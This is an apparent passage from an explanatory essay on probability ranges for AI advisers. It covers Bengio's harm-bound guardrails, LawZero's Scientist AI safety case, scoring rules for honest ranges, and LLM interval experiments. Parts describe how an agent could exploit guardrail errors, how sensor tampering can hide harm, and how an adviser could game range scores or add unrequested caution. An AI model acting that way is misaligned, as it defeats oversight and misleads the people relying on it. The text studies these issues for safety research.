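A smaller α gives a stronger guarantee but lets less plausible theories block an action. Heavy pollution drops out of the set once α is above 0.05, and patchy pollution drops out above about 0.26. The rule for discarding distributions in an earlier section had an arbitrary cut-off, but here the theorem at least links the cut-off to the risk of discarding the true theory.

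The guaranteed probabilities describe the method, like the percentage for a confidence interval, and they hold whichever theory is true. According to the adviser's posteriors, the bound of 0.30 has a 95 percent chance of being high enough, not 70 percent.

The bound also depends on how finely the adviser divides its theories. Suppose it splits heavy pollution into ten versions, one for each possible source, and each has a posterior of 0.005. If α stays at 0.015, all ten are excluded and the bound falls from 0.90 to 0.30, although the adviser has learned nothing. To keep the 95 percent guarantee, the adviser would have to divide α by ten, because each version's prior is also ten times smaller. An adviser should therefore report α and the smallest prior it gave to any theory it takes seriously.

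### A bound built from precise weights

The highest probability in a credible set is an upper probability in the sense of the earlier sections. With α at 0.015, the adviser could also report the lowest probability, giving a range of 0.02 to 0.90. Unlike the members of an ordinary credal set, which need no weights, every theory here has a precise posterior, which determines whether it is included. An authority that fully trusted those posteriors could use the weighted average, 0.134.

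The bound suits an authority that trusts the weights enough to ignore very implausible theories but not enough to average with them, which is a reasonable position. Under other defensible priors, the posterior for heavy pollution might be 0.02 or 0.10 instead of 0.05. If the other two theories kept their relative weights, the average would range from 0.11 to 0.17, but the bound would still be 0.90.

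A report of the bound can also identify the theory that produces it, which helps the authority decide what to test. With α at 0.015, a sediment sample would remove heavy pollution from the set if its result were about 3.5 times as likely under each of the other theories as under heavy pollution. That would lower the bound only to 0.30. Lowering it to 0.02 would require a result about 23 times as likely if the sediment is clean as if it is polluted in either way.

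### The exploding bandit experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a bandit problem with ten arms. Each arm had ten known features, each either 0 or 1, and a hidden list of ten 0s and 1s determined which features earned a reward. An arm's average reward was the number of places where both its features and the hidden list had a 1, and random noise was added to each reward. The agent favoured arms that it expected to give high rewards, but any reward above a fixed limit made the machine explode and ended the game. They set the limit at the average reward of the best arm in a typical game, so that seeking reward conflicted with safety. A game lasted at most 25 turns, and they ran 10,000 games for each setting.

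| Guardrail | What it compared with the threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | The true probability of an explosion | Almost no explosions at low thresholds, many at 0.1 |
| Average | The average over all theories | No explosions at low thresholds, frequent ones at higher thresholds, and generally less reward than the cheating guardrail |
| Highest product | The simplest bound | Very cautious, like the credible set with a low α |
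| Credible set, α near 0 | The highest probability in a large set | Few explosions and little reward, because it rejected almost everything |
| Credible set, middling α | The highest probability in a smaller set | Similar to the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Credible set, α near 1 | Nearly always the leading theory's probability | Frequent explosions |

The cheating guardrail's failures at a threshold of 0.1 come from repeated risk-taking. An agent that takes a 10 percent risk on each of 25 turns has a 93 percent chance of at least one explosion. Limiting the risk of each action therefore doesn't keep the total risk under the same limit, even when the probabilities are exactly right.

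In a separate test, the agent chose arms at random, without a guardrail or explosions. When α was large, the credible-set bound was at least as high as the true probability of harm more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a true probability of 0.5, a large α usually made the bound too low. The good overall result came from the less dangerous actions, where a guardrail matters least.

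There were 1,024 possible hidden lists, each with the same prior, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless α is below about 0.001. A 95 percent guarantee needs an α below 0.00005. Values of α that let the agent earn a lot may well lie outside that range.

The experiment gives little reason to prefer the bound to the average, but the test favoured averaging. The researchers drew the hidden list at random from the same even distribution that the agent used as its prior, so the agent's weights were exactly right. The main argument for the bound is that the weights may be wrong, and the experiment didn't test that case.

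### When the bound is wrong or too cautious

Every version of the bound relies on realizability, the assumption that the true theory is on the list. If a toxic alga threatens the oysters and none of the three sediment theories accounts for it, the true probability of harm could exceed even 0.90.

More data may not reveal the omission. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a learner with only two theories. Suppose the first puts the probability of heads at 0.9 and the second puts it at 0.1. Three more heads than tails makes the first theory 729 times as credible as the second, and three more tails than heads does the reverse. As the tosses continue, the learner will swing infinitely often between near-certainty in one false theory and near-certainty in the other.

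The bound can also be far too high, because some simple theories might fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour for the agent to learn from.

Rejecting an action is not always the cautious choice. Suppose that leaving the sediment in place also endangers the oysters, because storms stir it up, and that the probability of harm is 0.01 if the sediment is clean, 0.25 if it is patchy and 0.95 if it is heavily polluted. An authority that refuses to dredge because of the 0.90 upper bound would then face a bound of 0.95, although the average probability of harm is higher for dredging (0.134) than for leaving the sediment alone (0.117). The adviser should calculate bounds for every option, including doing nothing, and for the difference between options under each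 theory.

Tampering with the record of harm creates another problem. Suppose the adviser learns about oyster deaths only from a sensor. One theory predicts when oysters die, and another predicts when the sensor reports deaths. While the sensor works, both theories fit the data equally well, so their relative weights stay the same. If someone disables the sensor and deaths go unrecorded, the data will favour the theory about sensor reports. The vault camera example in the first section has the same problem.

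A small α gives partial protection, because the credible set will then very probably contain both theories until the sensor first fails. If the theory about real deaths also counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to tamper. But once an attempt has succeeded, the set may no longer include that theory.

All of this assumes a "Bayesian oracle" that can calculate the posteriors and harm probabilities. In a forum post that introduced the work under the same title, a co-author agreed that obtaining one is probably the hard part, and described the goal as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety. Bengio points out in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that more computing power can bring estimates closer to the true posteriors without more data, so guardrails of this kind might improve as AI does. But errors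 would remain, and an agent looking for plans that the guardrail accepts might find those errors.

### LawZero's safety case for a Scientist AI

LawZero, a nonprofit research organisation where Bengio is scientific director, has since worked on such a predictor, which it calls a Scientist AI. In July 2026 it published a safety case, an organised argument that a system is safe under stated conditions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers can train an AI system to predict the consequences of actions without giving it goals of its own.

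The training data would distinguish facts from claims. If trawler owners call the fishery healthy in a press release, the data would record that "the owners said that the fishery is healthy". "The fishery is healthy" would be a separate statement, and the system would have to assign it a probability when explaining why the owners said so. Developers could then ask about the fishery itself rather than about what a person would say.

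The training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning it never favours a predictor because of what its answers cause. A predictor could learn that forecasting a collapse makes the authority cut fishing quotas, but training would not favour it for causing the cuts. Separate, auditable code would decide which answers to release. It would withhold any answer whose release would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set factor, compared with giving no answer.

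Some forecasts change the outcome they describe. Suppose publishing a probability *q* of collapse leads to quota cuts that make the actual probability 0.6 − 0.5*q*. Only a forecast of 0.4 remains correct after publication. Other cases may have several such forecasts, and the code would need an explicit rule for choosing among them, such as picking the one with the lowest risk of harm. An adviser should disclose that choice, because it affects what happens as well as what people expect.

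The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. It groups predictors by how far their answers are from the correct posterior. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and let *C* be the largest factor by which training can multiply a group's share. The probability is then at most *C* × *R*. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

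The proof takes only a few lines, so the strength of the bound depends almost entirely on whether *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, serious harm occurs only if a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot misjudges 100 critical messages for each of 100 users. If each error independently had a 1 percent chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000). They argue that *C* is small because training never rewards harmful effects and so does not select for dangerous predictors.

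The example assumes independence only for illustration, and the theorem doesn't require it. But errors in a neural network often have a common cause. A predictor that failed to recognise gradual manipulation, for example, could misjudge all 10,000 messages. Bengio and colleagues accept that harmful errors might coincide with common kinds of variation between predictors, which would make *R* much larger. They also say that nobody can calculate *C* or *R* directly in practice. Tests could show that a claimed value is too low, but could not certify it.

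The wider argument also requires realizability, and nobody may have rigged the prior or the data. Many individually acceptable answers must not add up to an unacceptable risk, as repeated 10 percent risks did in the bandit experiment. The method for separating facts from claims exists only as a list of requirements. *Probabilistic Methods*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists choosing the prior, checking how well a system approximates the posterior, and testing honesty as open problems.

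Eliciting latent knowledge also remains only partly solved. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem assumes that a system is rewarded for matching an evaluator's verdict, and the Scientist AI would not be. But it might still learn to treat "the fishery is healthy" as meaning something like "experts accept that the fishery is healthy". Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn the ordinary meaning because that meaning explains more of the data, and they call for experiments to check. A summary of Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* describes a system that may withhold knowledge but won't lie. Withholding knowledge would still be a serious flaw in an adviser whose job is to warn of harm.

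In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero claims there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This is plausible for the predictor's training, where the same errors would make it both less accurate and more dangerous. It isn't true of the whole system, because a stricter guardrail withholds more answers that would have been useful. LawZero notes that the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built around the predictor.

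### One number or a report of disagreement

The Scientist AI's predictor averages over theories. It can generate statements that might explain a question, estimate how likely each is to be true, and average the answers they imply. It then returns one probability, which the guardrail uses without searching for the most alarming credible theory. For the dredging, a perfect predictor would return 0.134.

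The theorem defines danger using the same posterior. If the sediment were heavily polluted, a perfect predictor could let the dredging go ahead despite a 90 percent chance of harm, and this would not count as dangerous under the theorem. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that whether the posterior covers the relevant hazards is a separate question. The 2024 bound partly addresses this question because it accounts for hazards that only a minority theory predicts.

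The predictor can also estimate whether the exact posterior probability lies within a given interval. Such an interval reflects uncertainty due to limited computing power, so it would shrink to 0.134 as computing power grew, even though the three theories would still disagree.

An overseer could recover the disagreement by asking more questions. The predictor accepts conditional questions, so the authority could ask how probable it is that the sediment is clean, patchy or heavily polluted, and how probable harm is in each case. The answers would be enough to calculate both the average and the bound, but only if someone thought to ask about heavy pollution or the system listed it among its explanations.

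## Rewarding an adviser for an honest range

An authority that asks for a range needs some assurance that the range matches the adviser's evidence. Developers already train AI systems by rewarding some outputs over others, so they could naturally try rewarding honest reports. Statisticians have good ways to reward honesty in a forecaster with a point probability, but honest ranges are much harder to reward.

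### Why the Brier score rewards an honest number

A scoring rule grades a forecast once people can see the outcome. One example is the Brier score, the squared error from the study of forecasting tournaments, where lower is better. Suppose the adviser's credence in collapse is *p* and it reports *q*. It expects a score of

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The adviser can't affect *p*(1 − *p*). The second term is 0 if it reports *q* = *p* and positive otherwise. With a credence of 0.35, it expects a penalty of 0.2275 from an honest report and 0.25 from reporting 0.5.

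A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster with a point credence never expects to score better by reporting something else, and strictly proper if they expect every other report to score worse. The Brier score is strictly proper. So is the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

### How a range turns into 0.5

An adviser with a range of 0.1 to 0.6 has to pick one number before the Brier score can grade it. Suppose it guards against its worst expected score, much as maximin guards against the lowest expected utility. The expected score above can also be written as *q*² + *p*(1 − 2*q*), which makes the worst case easy to find:

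- If *q* is below 0.5, the worst case is *p* = 0.6. The expected score is then *q*² − 1.2*q* + 0.6, which keeps falling as *q* rises towards 0.5.
- If *q* is above 0.5, the worst case is *p* = 0.1. The expected score is then *q*² − 0.2*q* + 0.1, which rises with *q*.
- If *q* is 0.5, the expected score is 0.25 whatever *p* is.

The safest report is therefore exactly 0.5.

| Report | Expected score at *p* = 0.1 | at *p* = 0.35 | at *p* = 0.6 | Worst |
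|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.35 | 0.1525 | 0.2275 | 0.3025 | 0.3025 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

At a collapse probability of 0.5, the smaller barrier is worth 26 points and the full barrier 0. An authority that saw only the 0.5 would think the choice was easy, although the adviser's range leaves it open. At the midpoint of the range, 0.35, the full barrier is worth more.

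Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025) prove in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* that, under the Brier score, a maximin forecaster reports 0.5 if its range contains 0.5, and otherwise reports the end of its range nearest to 0.5. Ranges of 0 to 1 and 0.45 to 0.55 therefore produce the same report. The report also depends on the scoring rule. The paper describes another strictly proper rule whose safe report is about 0.577, so an adviser scored by that rule would give a different answer on the same evidence.

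The same paper offers a way to recover the range. The authority can ask for every E-admissible forecast, meaning every forecast that is best under some distribution in the adviser's set. Under any strictly proper scoring rule, those forecasts are exactly the probabilities in the set. But this works only if the adviser co-operates, because the rule scores only one forecast and doesn't penalise the adviser for leaving others off the list.

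### Three impossibility results

A more direct approach would be to score the range itself. In 2012 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no strictly proper rule for lower and upper probabilities can give real-valued scores that change continuously with the forecast. According to *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025), this means a scoring rule must either weaken the incentive for honesty or let more precise forecasts score better than some ranges whatever happens. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane later worked on the method of listing admissible forecasts.

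Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring imprecise credences*, apply a slightly more general version to the philosophy of belief. They assume that inaccuracy is a single number, that it depends only on the belief and on whether the event happens, and that similar ranges have similar inaccuracy. They add two conditions on rationality. A person who counts one belief state as rational must also count as rational any state that is at least as accurate whatever happens. A rational person counts only their own belief state as rational, a condition called strict immodesty. No measure of inaccuracy for ranges can satisfy all these assumptions.

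Suppose two ranges had the same score if the fishery collapses. One would then be at least as accurate as the other whatever happened, and a person who held the other would have to count both as rational. Strict immodesty forbids that, so every range needs its own score in the event of collapse. But a range has two ends that can move separately, and its score is a single number. The range 0.1 to 0.6 can become 0.3 to 0.8 by raising the bottom first or the top first. The score passes through the same intermediate values on both routes, so two different ranges must share a score.

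Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler give up strict immodesty. They argue that dropping continuity instead would require a measure that jumps almost everywhere, and that allowing infinite scores doesn't help. They require only that rational people count their own beliefs among the rational ones. They prove that any measure meeting this requirement and a few further conditions gives a range the same score as some single number inside it. If that number is the midpoint, "0 to 1" always scores the same as "0.5", and they accept that such a score is useless for finding out what someone believes. They don't treat this as an argument against ranges, because a range expresses the quality of the evidence, which accuracy about one event doesn't measure.

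James Joyce prefers to deny that the inaccuracy of a range is a single number. Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, gives one proof that treats accuracy as a number and another that allows it to be any kind of object. The first assumes that the measure behaves normally for point credences, and that a coherent belief state is less accurate than a rival in one outcome only if it is more accurate in another. It follows that for every range on a yes-or-no question, some point credence is exactly as accurate whatever happens. The second covers only ranges centred on 0.5. It shows that if accuracy depends only on the credences and on what is true, a credence of 0.5 is never less accurate than such a range.

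Schoenfield concludes that if some evidence does require imprecise credences, an interest in accuracy can't explain why. Philosophers can look for another justification. But if developers reward an adviser only for accuracy, then under these assumptions some single number will earn it as much as its honest range.

### Announcing how the authority will use the range

Singh and colleagues prove a starker result. If a scoring rule must give an honest range at least as good an expected score as any other report, under every distribution in the range, then it must give every report the same score. Under such a rule, a forecaster that knew nothing would have to do at least as well by reporting "0 to 1" as by reporting any exact figure, even when that figure was right. A forecaster certain of that figure would have to do at least as well by reporting it as by reporting "0 to 1". The two reports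 must therefore earn the same score, and the argument extends to all other reports.

They trace the problem to indecision. An adviser with a range can't rank its possible reports, just as the authority couldn't rank the two barriers. Their remedy is for the authority to supply the missing rule:

1. The authority tells the adviser its plans, its utilities and the rule by which it will choose a plan from a range, such as maximin.
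2. The adviser uses the same rule to compare its possible reports, and then reports a range.
3. The authority applies the rule to the report and chooses a plan.
4. Once the outcome is clear, the adviser earns a fixed fee plus a share of the plan's utility.

The adviser can't gain by misreporting, because its true range leads to the plan that the shared rule ranks highest. But other reports may earn just as much. A maximin authority builds the smaller barrier if the adviser reports 0.1 to 0.6, and also if it reports 0.6 alone. Singh and colleagues prove that a false report can earn as much as the true range under every rule that prefers one plan to another whenever the plan has higher expected utility under all the distributions.

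The authority can close the gap by drawing and applying its rule only after the adviser reports a range. Beforehand, it announces only the lottery from which it will draw. Each rule in the lottery turns the range into one probability by taking a fixed weighted average of its two ends.

For a small case, suppose the authority sets a fishing restriction on a dial from 0 to 1. The outcome counts as 1 if the fishery collapses and 0 if it survives, and the authority's loss is the squared gap between the setting and the outcome. The best setting for a known probability is that probability. The authority will toss a fair coin and set the dial to the bottom of the reported range on heads, or to the top on tails. The adviser's penalty is the authority's loss. It evaluates heads using its own lowest probability, 0.1, and tails using its own highest, 0.6. If it reports a range from *l* to *u*, its expected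 penalty is

½[0.09 + (*l* − 0.1)²] + ½[0.24 + (*u* − 0.6)²].

| Report | Expected penalty on heads | Expected penalty on tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.165 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.175 |
| 0.35 only | 0.1525 | 0.3025 | 0.2275 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The honest range has the lowest penalty, and changing either end raises it. Singh and colleagues use a lottery over all possible weights, but the two extreme weights are enough here. In their simulation, a forecaster with a range of 0.4 to 0.6 had a unique best report only under the randomised score, and that report was the true range.

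The scheme relies on the adviser adopting whichever rule the authority draws. An adviser that instead applied maximin to the whole arrangement, including the coin toss, would report 0.5 for both ends of its range. One that averaged its range would report 0.35 for both. Ordinary reinforcement learning is closer to averaging, because it favours whatever earns the most reward across the training cases. If 35 percent of otherwise indistinguishable fisheries collapsed, training on this penalty would push both ends towards 0.35. The scheme therefore gets an honest range from an adviser that already reasons with ranges in the required way, but it wouldn't by itself train a system to do so.

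The scheme also requires a different best plan for every probability, which the dial provides but the three barriers don't. With only the barriers, a report of 0.2 to about 0.504 leads to the same plan as 0.1 to 0.6 for every pair of weights, so both reports earn the same. The authority would have to add artificial choices, such as the dial, to tell them apart. But it would not have to choose a real barrier by lot. Since the chance of collapse is the same under every plan, it could calculate afterwards what the drawn plan would have earned and reward the adviser accordingly.

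### Ranges that are too wide or too narrow

An adviser can avoid blame by reporting a range so wide that no outcome counts against it, or seem useful by reporting a narrower range than its evidence supports. Simple scores for ranges tend to encourage one or the other.

*Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* compares the accuracy of a range to the distance between a café and New York's Central Park, which people usually measure to the park's nearest edge. If a scoring rule likewise uses the point in the range nearest to the truth, "0 to 1" always gets a perfect score. If it uses the farthest point, a single number inside the range always scores better than the range.

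| Report | Nearest point: Brier score if collapse | if survival | Farthest point: Brier score if collapse | if survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| 0.35 only | 0.4225 | 0.1225 | 0.4225 | 0.1225 |

The philosopher Jason Konek takes a weighted average of the two, with weights that reflect how much a person values getting close to the truth compared with avoiding error. The paper objects that the best width for the range then depends on those values rather than on how much the evidence reveals about the chances.

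Its own proposal measures accuracy against objective chances instead of outcomes. The best range is the narrowest one that includes every chance the evidence leaves open. If the evidence allows a coin's chance of heads to be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, the range should run from 0.2 to 0.8. This rule penalises both kinds of gaming, but nobody can observe a real fishery's chance of collapse. Examiners could apply the rule to simulated fisheries, where they set the chances and decide what evidence to reveal. Good marks on simulations would not guarantee honesty elsewhere, given the impossibility theorem about honest training in the first section.

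Asking for betting prices can also encourage very wide ranges. Schervish and colleagues consider a bookie who must offer a buying price and a selling price for a ticket that pays 1 if an event happens. If the gambler already knows the answer, a bookie who buys above 0 and sells below 1 is certain to lose. The safe choice is to buy at 0 and sell at 1, which reveals nothing about the bookie's beliefs. An adviser that expected better-informed critics to exploit any mistake would have a similar reason to report "0 to 1".

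### What calibration means for a range

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, calls a set of point forecasts calibrated if the probabilities add up to the number of events that occur. If an adviser gives each of 100 fisheries a 0.35 chance of collapse, the forecasts are calibrated if 35 collapse. Calibration is useful when the stakes are equal, because someone who knows how many events will happen can work out the total utility without knowing which ones will.

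A calibration check can miss large errors if it pools different kinds of cases. Suppose 10 of 100 northern fisheries collapse and 60 of 100 southern ones do. An adviser that gave every northern fishery 0.6 and every southern one 0.1 would correctly predict 70 collapses in total but mislead both regions. The authority should therefore check calibration separately wherever the stakes or the decisions differ.

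A natural test for ranges is whether the number of events falls between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. A hundred reports of "0.1 to 0.6" pass if between 10 and 60 fisheries collapse. If the adviser had narrowed them to "0.3 to 0.4" and 55 collapsed, it would fail. But a hundred reports of "0 to 1" pass whatever happens, so the test can detect an adviser that overstates its precision but not one that gives needlessly wide ranges. An authority should therefore also check how wide the ranges are.

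Rewarding the narrowest ranges that pass could encourage the adviser to give ranges that are too narrow. If 35 of every 100 fisheries in the test collapsed, the adviser could pass by reporting "0.35" every time. That report would be fine if future cases had the same mixture of northern and southern fisheries. But if the mixture could change and the adviser couldn't tell the two kinds apart, the frequency of collapse could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6, and that wider range would be the better report. The test therefore needs groups of cases that differ as much as future ones might.

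Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, study data of this kind, where the probability can change from one case to the next. They score a range by the loss of someone who uses it to make a maximin choice. They find that the forecast with the best score need not be calibrated, although the two goals coincide for point forecasts. For example, if the authority uses maximin, "0.1 to 0.6" and "0.5" both lead it to set the dial at 0.5, so they earn the same score, but 0.5 doesn't match the frequency in either region.

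Fröhlich and Williamson also show that a range may be necessary when the forecaster doesn't know the user's losses in advance. A report of 0.5 is enough for a maximin authority with this dial, but it could mislead a fishing co-operative with different losses. An adviser writing for several readers therefore has more reason to give the full range, even if a score based on one reader's decision would not reward it.

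### Outcomes that arrive too late

All these methods need an outcome, and the authority will have to wait up to 50 years for this one. By then the developers will probably have replaced the adviser many times.

Scoring only the cases that finish early would make the problem worse. A fishery can collapse in its third year, but nobody can confirm that it has survived for 50 years until the 50 years are over. Suppose 8 of 100 fisheries have collapsed after ten years and the forecasts for the other 92 are still open. If developers scored only those 8, an adviser that had predicted certain collapse for all 100 would get the best score.

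Developers could test the adviser on old cases instead, for example by giving it only the records available in 1970 and asking about the following 50 years. But a language model's training data may include what happened to those fisheries, in which case it would be reproducing the answer rather than forecasting it. Developers could also have a panel of experts grade the forecast after ten years, but the adviser might then learn to predict the panel's verdict, which is the problem described in the first section.

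A better option is to score the near-term forecasts that each end of the range implies. If the model behind 0.1 predicts plenty of young fish in five years and the model behind 0.6 predicts few, the adviser can give a probability for each survey result under each model. The authority can then score those probabilities with the Brier rule as the results come in. If one model scores poorly, the authority has a reason to distrust that end of the range. But five years of surveys can't test an assumption that matters only in the fortieth year, such as how the fish will cope with much warmer water.

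## What language models report when asked for ranges

An authority could ask its adviser, probably a language model, for a range. Researchers have begun to test how language models respond to such requests. Most of the tests use quiz questions or small gambles, so they show more about how models give ranges than about how far to trust a forecast for the fishery.

### Four ways to ask

The usual method is to ask a model for an answer and a percentage confidence. *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (Yang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup. England and Wales hosted it together, and both are in the United Kingdom. If a model reports low confidence in "England", the single percentage doesn't show whether the model lacks information about the hosts or the question is ambiguous.

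The researchers wrote prompts for four other kinds of report. A program checks each reply and prompts the model again if the numbers break a basic rule.

| Method | What the model states for each answer | Rule the program enforces | Measure of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting prices | The most it would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the answer is correct | No negative prices, and a total of exactly $1 | Entropy, which is higher when the prices are more evenly spread |
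| Probability intervals | The smallest plausible and largest defensible probability | Lower probabilities total at most 1 | Width of the interval, or 1 minus the total of the lower probabilities |
| Credal set | One probability, collected from several models or several runs | Probabilities total at most 1 | The same, using the lowest and highest probabilities collected |
| Possibility scores | How plausible the answer is, from 0 to 1, with a further score for any unlisted answer | None, but the program rescales the top score to 1 | The second-highest score |

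Width applies to a single answer, while the total of the lower probabilities applies to a whole question. Both give 0.5 for the fishery. The lower probabilities are 0.1 for collapse and 0.4 for survival, which leaves 0.5 unassigned, and the range for collapse, from 0.1 to 0.6, is also 0.5 wide.

The betting prompt doesn't allow an imprecise report. With the adviser's credal set, the buying prices for collapse and survival would total only $0.50, so the program would reject them and repeat the prompt until the model gave a single probability distribution.

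The check on intervals, by contrast, is too weak. A model could report 0.1 to 0.6 for collapse and 0.2 to 0.5 for survival, and the program would accept it because the lower bounds total only 0.3. But if the probability of survival is at most 0.5, the probability of collapse must be at least 0.5, so its lower bound of 0.1 is too low. An authority that asks for intervals should check each one against the others, or ask only about collapse and calculate the bounds for survival.

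### Noise and ignorance in a letter puzzle

Yang and colleagues tested the prompts on a puzzle that let them control how much the model knew. The model sees examples of a hidden rule that changes strings of letters, and must apply the rule to a new string. The rule moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet and then brings the last letter to the front, so APPLE becomes RNCCY. The researchers also put random letters of the example outputs into lower case. Even someone who knows the rule can't predict the exact output because of this noise, but more examples make the rule easier to find. The researchers ignored case when marking the answers.

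The researchers used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. With 80 examples, raising the chance of a lower-case letter from 0 to 50 percent steadily increased the uncertainty in the betting prices and in the ordinary confidence figure, but the intervals hardly changed. The researchers then fixed that chance at 25 percent and increased the number of examples. The model made fewer mistakes and its intervals narrowed roughly in step, but the ordinary confidence figure still indicated high uncertainty.

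The intervals therefore distinguished ignorance from randomness, much as a credal set distinguishes a coin of unknown bias from a fair one. If the same held for the fishery, the authority could take a wide range as a sign that more surveys might help. But this result comes from one small model and one puzzle. The puzzle had a fixed rule that more examples would reveal, whereas past surveys can't show how the fishery would respond to much warmer water.

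### Confidence on quiz questions

The researchers then tested GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions with known answers. MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and MAQA and AmbigQA contain open-ended questions. The table covers only questions with one correct answer. Each figure is an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An uninformative score would get 0.5.

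| Method | GPT-5: MMLU-Pro | MAQA | AmbigQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro: MMLU-Pro | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence figure | 0.859 | 0.758 | 0.776 | 0.733 | 0.689 | 0.669 |
| Confidence in the best of four guesses | 0.873 | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.765 | 0.703 | 0.670 |
| Probability intervals | 0.862 | 0.771 | 0.771 | 0.786 | 0.730 | 0.713 |
| Credal set from five runs | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.793 | 0.747 | 0.698 | 0.598 |
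| Possibility scores | 0.874 | 0.723 | 0.743 | 0.786 | 0.681 | 0.678 |

For GPT-5, intervals were no real improvement on a plain confidence figure. They were better by 0.003 on MMLU-Pro and 0.013 on MAQA and worse by 0.004 on AmbigQA, and all three differences are smaller than the variation between repeats of the experiment. For Gemini, intervals were better by between 0.04 and 0.05 on every dataset. Intervals had the best average rank of the ten methods tested, but for GPT-5 the credal set from five runs was better on all three datasets. For Gemini on AmbigQA, the credal set was clearly worse than the plain figure.

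On questions with several correct answers, betting prices detected the ambiguity better than any other method tested, including asking the model directly how likely the question was to be ambiguous. Yang and colleagues also compared the models' probabilities with how often each answer appeared alongside the question's subject in a large body of text. Intervals tended to be wider when the gap between the two was larger, which is further evidence that width reflects missing knowledge.

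However, the figures in the table depend only on how a method ranks the answers. If a model divided the width of every interval by ten, its AUROC would stay the same. An adviser could therefore match the best scores here and still report 0.33 to 0.38 for the fishery when its evidence supports nothing narrower than 0.1 to 0.6.

### Which decision rule fits the models' answers

Yang and colleagues also had a model choose one answer to each AmbigQA question, and checked which decision rule would have made the same choice. When only a correct answer scores, maximin picks the answer with the highest lower probability, and maximax picks the one with the highest upper probability. If the model gives England a probability of 0.4 to 0.5 and Wales 0.2 to 0.6, maximin picks England and maximax picks Wales.

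Two other rules used single probabilities. One picked the answer with the highest stated probability, and the other picked the one with the highest average probability across several clarified versions of the question. Maximin matched the model's choices more often than any of the other three rules.

This is weak evidence that models reason by maximin. On many questions, all four rules will agree because one answer has the highest probability by every measure. The rules based on single probabilities also relied on different prompts, which may account for part of the difference. The comparison with maximax is fairer because both rules used the same intervals, but the researchers didn't test the Hurwicz rules between the two. A rule that put 70 percent of the weight on the worst case might have fitted just as well.

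Still, if a model's choices tend to follow the lower ends of its ranges, it may recommend the smaller barrier out of caution the authority never asked for.

### Ranges built from disagreement

Developers can build a range from several models instead of asking one model for it. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) uses five adapters, small sets of extra weights that each adjust the same underlying model. The researchers trained the adapters on resampled versions of the same data, with different settings. An answer's lower and upper probabilities are the lowest and highest that any adapter gives it.

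The system then applies interval dominance, which Troffaes suggested as a first filter. If only one answer remains, the system gives it. Otherwise, it lists all the remaining answers. The adviser's ranges for the fishery's collapse and survival overlap, so the system would list both.

Open-ended answers need extra steps, because adapters can give the same answer in different words. The system writes out the likely answers in full and uses each adapter to identify which ones mean the same thing. It groups answers only when all five adapters match them, then adds up the probabilities within each group. Some probability always remains for answers it didn't write out. The system adds this remainder to every group's upper probability, which makes it harder to justify giving a single answer.

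Manchingal and colleagues tested the method on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, it gave a single answer 73 to 91 percent of the time, and 89 to 98 percent of those answers were correct. They also sorted the questions into 30 groups by confidence. The intervals contained the share of correct answers in 24 groups. Most of the misses were in the most confident groups, where the five adapters' outputs were too similar.

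The system also became more cautious when its evidence was bad. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, it gave a single answer to 31 to 48 percent of questions, depending on the model. When the researchers swapped in the wrong passage, that fell to 4 to 8 percent. An adviser with the wrong estuary's catch records should likewise become less willing to commit to one answer.

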